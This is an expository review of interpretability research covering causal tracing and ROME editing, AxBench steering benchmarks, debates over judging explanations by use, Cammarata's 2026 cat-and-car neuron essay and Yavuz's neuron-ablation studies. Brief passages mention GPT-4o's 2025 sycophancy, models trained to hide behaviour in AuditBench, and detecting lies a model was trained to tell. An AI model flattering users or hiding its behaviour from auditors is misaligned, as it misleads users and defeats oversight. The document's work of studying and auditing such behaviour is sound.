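In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that researchers who know where a model stores a fact also know where to change it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

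They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right city. She then restores the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) ÷ (original probability − probability with noise)

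In their example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some MLP layers brought it back to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be (0.462 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

The editing method ROME changes facts at a layer that was chosen using average tracing results. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts where edits to individual facts succeed. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could insert a false answer there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

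They then measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor accounted for. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict, and this result alone is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all of these, the layer accounted for an average of 58.5% of the variation. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added that much only when the editing task used the same noisy inputs as the tracing.

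One explanation Hase and colleagues offer is that information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer may override what the model has stored at others. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They find this puzzling, though, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it.

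Their other explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry the information when the model runs normally, while editing shows where a change to the weights can produce a new answer. An edit can therefore work in places that don't normally carry the information. Makelov and colleagues later found that ROME's edits resemble interventions through a normally inactive route, which supports this explanation.

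If it is right, the poor correlation doesn't refute what tracing found about where information is. But the correlation undermines a common way of confirming such findings, which is to edit the part of the network that tracing picked out and check that the behaviour changes. In GPT-J, the edit would probably have worked at most other layers too. For the edit to count as evidence, a researcher needs to show that it works better in the part tracing picked out than elsewhere.

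### Comparisons with simpler methods

In steering studies, the usual evidence for a feature is that strengthening it makes the model talk about the corresponding concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether simpler methods do this better. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They took the concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features, so each concept had a matching feature, at least according to the labels.

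The detection test measured how well a method could tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to everything.

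| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
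| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Subtracting one average from another takes almost no effort, yet it beat the autoencoders at both tasks. Prompting, which needs no access to the model's activations, was by far the best at steering.

Much of the autoencoders' poor performance at detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best separated their training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But choosing features this way didn't improve steering, so a feature that is good at detecting a concept isn't necessarily good at producing it. Counting words also scores 0.914 without using the model's internals, so a similar score for a feature is little evidence that the feature captures more than the presence of certain words.

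In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the AxBench result. They used labelled data to select and relabel autoencoder features, which then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This supports the view that the directions were better than their original labels suggested. But LoRA was well behind prompting in the original comparison. Autoencoders are appealing because they can find features nobody has thought to look for, and needing labelled data removes some of that appeal. AxBench didn't test this ability, since it supplied the concepts in advance.

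Hendrycks and Hiscott report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to its research on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. On one practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline.

Later that year Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, and several colleagues proposed that the field judge its work by measurable tasks. As Joshi and colleagues summarise the proposal, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge their work by results on those tasks instead of by scores such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. For example, a team that wants to prevent deception could start by trying to detect lies that it has trained a model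 to tell.

### The case for judging explanations by their use

A practical task gives researchers less freedom to choose a flattering measure of success. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argues that research should have either a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful or some contact with empirical results. He thinks the easiest way to get that contact is to keep improving performance on a task. He would support work that isn't competitive yet, provided that somebody eventually compares it with the alternatives.

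The participants also give a reason to distrust the usual alternative, the share of a model's performance that an explanation recovers. Suppose that a crude predictor based on word frequencies has a loss of 5.0, a weak language model 2.06 and a strong one 2.0. The weak model achieves 98% of the strong model's improvement over the crude predictor (2.94 of 3.0). An explanation could therefore recover 98% of the strong model's performance without covering any of the abilities that the weak model lacks. One participant roughly estimates that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% would leave performance at the level of the older GPT-3.5. Another replies that the important differences between the two models may be concentrated in a few places, in which case an explanation could cover them without such a high overall score.

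One proposal in the dialogue would test understanding and usefulness together. Researchers would choose a task at which a large model is much better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add that mechanism to the small model. They would succeed if this closed 80% of the gap. An explanation that merely sounds right would be unlikely to pass, because a vague step such as "later heads process the surname" is not specific enough to build.

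### How a useful tool can rest on a false account

Usefulness is a poor test of truth when a false account would work equally well. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Their success is no evidence that the sphere exists, because the calculation works just as well if the Earth turns instead.

The same thing can happen with a detector of harmful requests. Suppose that in the test data, 95% of the harmful requests are rude and 95% of the harmless ones are polite. A direction that tracks rudeness will classify 95% of them correctly. It is a useful filter for messages like those in the test, but it will miss dangerous requests that are politely worded, which someone who labels it "harmful intent" would not expect.

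Joshi and colleagues object to Nanda and colleagues' criterion. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if the evidence rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They accept that tools can work without such evidence. For example, concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and steering can make a model refuse requests. But they also cite edited facts that reverted when people rephrased the question, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. They argue that for safety-critical uses, people need to know why a tool works to know when it will stop working.

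The case for usefulness can answer part of this objection. A team could include polite harmful requests in its test, and the evidence for the explanation behind the tool would grow stronger as the tool kept working through more such changes. But the team would then be choosing test cases on which rival explanations make different predictions, which requires knowing the rivals and goes beyond measuring usefulness.

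A true explanation can also be useless for a particular task, as causal tracing may be for choosing where to edit a model. Failure on one task should therefore lower a researcher's confidence in an explanation only to the extent that the explanation implied success. The AxBench results are strong evidence against relying on those autoencoder features for steering, but weaker evidence that the features are absent from the model's computation, because a feature can contribute slightly to many outputs and still be a poor way to force one of them.

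### Hendrycks and Hiscott's scepticism

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field has had enough time to show its worth. They say that more than a decade of work has produced exciting findings, none of which has held up, and that the returns are "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include saliency maps, BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset, sparse autoencoders, and a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. The researchers in that study spent months finding parts of the model that seemed to carry out one task, but those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

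Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the aim of mechanistic explanation is misguided. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a paragraph. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. Any explanation short enough to understand will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should study patterns across many neurons, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which identifies such patterns and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour.

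The argument from size is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does. It is less convincing against an explanation of one behaviour, which can be short even if an explanation of the rest of the model would be long. The point about unusual cases applies to both kinds of explanation, as the IOI circuit's failures on kisses and necklaces show.

AxBench also tested linear artificial tomography, a method from the work that introduced representation engineering, which is Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative to autoencoders. The method scored 0.712 on detection and 0.127 on steering, compared with 0.695 and 0.165 for the autoencoders. This is only one benchmark, and Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest and harder to attack. But if losing to simple baselines is a reason to give up on autoencoders, it is also a reason to doubt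 this method.

### Potts's reply

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, accepts some of these criticisms but not the conclusion. Christopher Potts is a Stanford linguist who helped develop AxBench, so he has no general loyalty to sparse autoencoders. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which should make them easier to understand than the living things biologists continue to study. He also gives examples to answer the charge that the field has improved nothing. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find what was then the best image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

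These examples contradict the claim that returns are close to zero. Not all of them support mechanistic explanations, because Potts counts any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. The induction heads are his most relevant case. They also show that an incomplete explanation can be useful, because researchers could use the idea of matching and copying without knowing everything else the heads do.

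He also warns against dismissing a whole field, since people once considered neural networks a dead end. This is a weak reason for caution, because most people remember the dismissed ideas that later succeeded and forget those that failed.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused it. Potts writes that he still has no safety success story. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become less reliable as the stakes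 rise.

The AuditBench results, which came out about six months later, agree with Potts's near-term bet, since the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model. They provide little evidence about his long-term bet, because his case for interpretability concerns models that behavioural tests can no longer catch, and the AuditBench models hid their behaviour only as well as they had been trained to.

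## The dispute over the cat-and-car neuron

Researchers may have misread one of their best-known examples of a polysemantic neuron, the cat-and-car neuron (4e:55) in InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took its responses to both cats and cars as a sign that it mixes unrelated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how puzzling over such neurons led researchers to the superposition hypothesis. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that the neuron detects one thing, a V shape.

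Cammarata was revising his own work. Besides co-writing the 2020 paper, he had studied the curve detectors and, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, launched OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. His new position also went against common opinion. A month earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* had recounted that researchers once hoped to match each neuron to a concept but soon learned that they couldn't.

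### What changed his mind

*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of opening a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spending a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show. The answer seemed obvious to him almost at once. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he told MIT Technology Review this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

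At that point he had only a new explanation for the old data. The 2020 reading included the claim that cats and cars have nothing relevant in common, and the evidence for it was that nobody had noticed a shared property. Suppose that people who look at a neuron's top examples spot a subtle shared property 30% of the time when there is one, and so miss it 70% of the time. If there is no such property, they will always find nothing (ignoring patterns they imagine). Finding nothing therefore favours an arbitrary mixture by a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

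A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already warned about this. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics might look at a direction that tracks entropy and see no pattern in the examples, although its meaning is simple.

But an explanation that comes to mind in five seconds can also be wrong, even if it feels obvious. The label "V shape" needs the same testing as any other.

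### Pointed shapes and round ones

Cammarata's case for the V shape includes new images that activate the neuron, images that don't, and shapes that suppress it. The examples below come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, IBTimes UK and Head Topics. The middle columns show what to expect under each reading.

| Input | If the neuron mixes cats and cars | If it detects a V shape | Reported result |
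|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's face | Probably fires, since it looks like a cat's | Fires | Fires |
| Nose of a bullet train | Probably fires, since it looks like the front of a car | Fires | Fires |
| Corner of a pool table | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
| V-shaped flames | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
| Snail's shell | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Doberman's face | Unclear | Unclear | Doesn't fire |
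| Rounded shapes | No particular effect | Lower activation, if the neuron contrasts pointed with round | Lower activation |

The pool table and the flames are the best evidence, because they resemble neither cats nor cars. Foxes and bullet trains add little. The suppression by round shapes is moderate evidence. Opposite shapes often suppress shape detectors, as curves at other orientations suppressed the curve detectors, but a neuron that helps tell cats from round-faced dogs might react the same way.

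The Doberman is harder to interpret. Its muzzle tapers and its ears are often pointed, so someone who knew only the label "V shape" might have expected the neuron to fire. A more exact label would specify which angles, sizes and positions count. The label also has to cover the cat legs mentioned in the 2020 paper, and although a pair of legs can form a V, many other things can too.

The strength of this evidence also depends on whether Cammarata predicted the examples or picked them from the neuron's top images after thinking of the V. Work on curve detectors suggests a more demanding test. A researcher could draw plain V shapes, rotate them and gradually round off the point. If the neuron detects only the shape, a bare V should activate it about as much as a cat's face with the same outline, and a car with a flat, square front should not activate it.

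Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, a news aggregator, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim may be closer to the truth than the one thezvi quotes, that the neuron is "not a cat and car neuron", but it is weaker and predicts less. Under the revised claim, a cat's face could activate the neuron more than a bare V does, so the drawn shapes would no longer be a clean test.

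Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If tests confirm this, it will be better evidence than anything about 4e:55 alone, because if neurons mixed objects arbitrarily, there would be no reason for the objects in each mixture to share a pose.

### From one neuron to a theory

Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron learns one pattern, extends it to related patterns, and extends those in turn. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition instead combines unrelated patterns in one neuron because they seldom occur at the same time.

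His best example, as quoted by thezvi, is a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He expected that this neuron would finally be an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. The Base64 result would be a remarkable coincidence if the neuron were an arbitrary mixture, because decoding leaves no room for interpretation. The Bengali result is weaker evidence, because a translator can often choose between several English words.

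The final "do it yourself" step shows how the theory could become too flexible. If each new meaning only has to resemble the previous one, the theory can connect almost any meanings. A strict test would use checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, to see when each meaning appeared. Recursive generalisation implies that "iy" comes before "diy" and "diy" before the full phrase. If "do it yourself" came first, the account of this neuron would be wrong, even though the three meanings are related.

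### Three percentages

Reports of the essay often put three numbers side by side, making it look as if the share of readable neurons rose from almost none to nearly all.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Sample | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | "Neuron poles" |
| What counted | A label's score, by the project's most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
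| Who judged | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with current AI tools | Goodfire, in preliminary audits |

thezvi points out that this is not an "apples-to-apples" jump. The 2023 figure depended on the quality of GPT-4's labels, so a neuron with a single clear meaning would fail if its label was poor. In 2026 the question was whether the neuron has one main meaning, and a neuron could pass even if nobody could predict its activations accurately.

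The change in the criterion matters far more than the small sample. With 500 random neurons, the margin of error on 70% is only about 4 percentage points. A researcher could measure the effect of the change by running the 2023 scoring procedure on the new labels for the same 500 neurons.

The third figure is for a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and it counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. A neuron with high activations for recipes and strongly negative ones for tax law would count as two poles with one meaning each, although most people would say that the neuron has two unrelated meanings. Counting poles is reasonable if later parts of the network treat the two ends differently, but a claim about 90% of poles is weaker than the same claim about 90% of neurons. Head Topics adds that the figures depend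 on the thresholds the auditors chose.

### Whether "one main job" could fail to fit

The audit found that 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These shares add up to about 100%, so the reported results have no category for a pole with two unrelated jobs. The auditors would presumably count such a pole as "not yet understood".

Cammarata's view is that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has found a good explanation yet. He lists five possible reasons: bad tools, bad explanations, a network that learned poorly, recursive generalisation and superposition. His list allows for superposition, but unless he says how long a search has to fail before it counts as evidence for superposition, every failure can be blamed on bad tools or bad explanations.

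Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that a network may categorize the world in unfamiliar ways, but it shows equally well that a clever enough observer can find a unifying label for almost any list. However, the label "made in Italy" does make risky predictions. The neuron should fire for Italian scooters and stay inactive for kiwifruit from New Zealand.

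The general claim needs a null model, because the annotators who studied BERT found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. Goodfire's auditors could estimate their own error rate by also judging artificial neurons, without being told which ones were artificial. Each artificial neuron would combine the top examples of two unrelated real ones.

Suppose the audit finds one main job for 95% of the poles that have one. If it also wrongly finds one for 20% of the artificial mixtures, an observed rate of 90% implies that about 93% of poles have one main job. If it wrongly finds one for 80% of the mixtures, the same observed rate implies only about 67%.

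*NeuronScope* (2026), a method designed to separate a neuron's meanings, gives a very different impression. It uses AI agents to break descriptions of a neuron into single conditions that a test could refute, then groups similar conditions into clusters. For instance, it might find that one neuron responds both to statements of cause and to certain uses of prepositions. One version found about five clusters per neuron at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata, since the five clusters could all be variations on one idea, but the number of meanings a neuron has depends on how finely the researcher divides them. Using both descriptions to predict the neuron's activations on new texts would show whether the single label or the five clusters describe it better.

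### The reactions

Some of the most enthusiastic responses came from OpenAI staff. Dean W. Ball, quoted by thezvi, thought the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. An employee who posts as roon expected people to remember it as a major moment in scientific history, and hoped that AI safety work could become a normal science.

Ball gave his reasons at more length in Hyperdimensional. He argued that researchers have perfect information about every neuron, which biologists never have about a cell, and that if single neurons are readable, AI agents could do much of the reading. He also warned that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

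Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of its examples seemed polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports another objection, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nanda also said that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

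Another observer, Evžen Wybitul, noticed that much of the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, thought the essay was fine. The specialists may have had less to learn from it, because Arora and colleagues had already shown that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Someone who believed that neurons were too tangled to interpret had more reason to change their mind than someone who knew that result, so both reactions could be reasonable.

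thezvi takes a middle position, that the work is an important update on how language models represent things but doesn't show that interpretability is nearly solved. The essay itself is more careful than some of its admirers. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that Cammarata separates his observations from his proposed explanations and from his speculation. He calls the whole a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper on the language-model experiments, which are also to cover much larger models such as Kimi K3. That paper will need to give the audit's criteria and error rates before anyone can weigh the 90%.

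His most ambitious claim is that each neuron researchers explain makes its neighbours easier to explain, because it limits what they can mean, as in a crossword. Explaining a whole network might therefore be easier than finding the parts responsible for something vague such as deception. The comparison holds only if a wrong label conflicts with the labels around it, as a wrong letter in a crossword conflicts with the crossing word. A label that allows for offshoots can be slightly wrong and still fit all the labels around it.

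### The Lion King demonstration

The essay also includes an intervention. Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The correct answer was Scar, the villain. The researchers used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons that they called the "Lion King" group. When they removed this group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

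These figures come from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), which calls the demonstration a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control. The control rules out the possibility that removing any 18 neurons would do the same damage. It doesn't show that the 18 neurons represent *The Lion King*. An attribution graph selects neurons that contribute to the answer, so removing them should lower the answer's probability whatever they represent.

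The new answer is also a character from *The Lion King*, so the model still had access to that knowledge. The riddle takes two steps, from the film to its hero Simba and from Simba to the villain who killed his father. A model that fails at the second step tends to answer "Simba". Yavuz found that small models often make this kind of mistake without any intervention, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Removing the group may therefore have interfered with the second step in some general way.

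The essay doesn't report how Goodfire chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons or what smaller groups would do. Yavuz considers these open questions and notes that the essay's main claims don't depend on this one example.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz studied the same kind of effect in models small enough to test exhaustively. For each question, he measured the effect of all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of a group of 12 neurons, including the empty one. His measure, which he calls the margin, was the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen alternative. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

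In his first study, he had Qwen3-0.6B answer ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. He selected the neurons whose removal hurt performance most, six by measuring the effect directly and six by estimating it from gradients.

| Test | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | About 0 |
| Set the same 12 to zero on ten new questions | −24% |
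| Replace the 12 with their activations from other capital questions | About 0 |

The first three results are the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters. The effects of the neurons in this group also added up almost perfectly, and subsets that had large effects on one wording of a question had large effects on other wordings too. A paper could have presented these 12 neurons as the model's "capital city" circuit.

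The fourth test is a content-matched control, a resample ablation that replaces the neurons' activations with those from very similar questions and so removes only what is specific to the original question. It had no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model relies on, which is the known risk of zero ablation. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular question, although they might on questions outside this format.

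The second study tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and kept those that a model could answer. He ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. If the margin falls by more than 100%, the model now ranks the intermediate answer, here "Simba", above the final one.

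| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains in which patching all 12 neurons reversed the preference | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Median fall in the margin | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Fall when the activations came from a different chain's full question | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Median fall when he patched the same neurons in a different chain | 18% | 9% | 11% |
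| Smallest subset that reversed the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Reversed chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

These groups did better than the one in the first study. They had little effect on other chains, so they are tied to their own question in some way. Patching lowered the logit of the right answer and raised that of the intermediate answer, which suggests that the activations carried something about Simba. But activations from an unrelated chain did about half as much damage as the matching ones, so part of the effect is general disruption. Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

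The full group was rarely needed to reverse the answer. In some chains a single neuron was enough, and in many, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. A researcher who had found only one of these subsets could have described it as the mechanism. The identifiability problem therefore also occurs in ordinary language models, for the kind of neuron group that researchers would report in a demonstration.

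Non-overlapping subsets need not be separate mechanisms, however. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons will reverse the answer, so the group can be split into three non-overlapping sets that each reverse it. If the margin is 7.5, reversing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The two cases differ only in the model's initial confidence, since the neurons do the same thing in both.

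Yavuz's results fit this arithmetic. Among the chains the full group reversed, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had non-overlapping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for one model, so this pattern needs to be tested again. He also identified the non-overlapping subsets by their margins, without checking what the model would write. In the *Lion King* chain, the four small subsets he did check in Qwen3-1.7B all produced "Simba" and contained the same two neurons.

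The study is small, with at most 11 chains per model and one random group per question. Yavuz also chose neurons mainly for their individual effects, which could miss some that matter only in combination. He used a different method on much smaller models and did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. He says his results don't refute the demonstration.

He recommends that anyone who reports such a group also report a content-matched control, the sizes of the sufficient subsets, and the model's original margin. Goodfire could report all three for its own neurons. A group of 18 has 262,144 subsets, but a random sample would show how the effect grows with size. For the control, the researchers could replace the group's activations with those from a similar riddle about another film. If Qwen3-32B still answered "Scar", they would have little reason to call the neurons a "Lion King" group.
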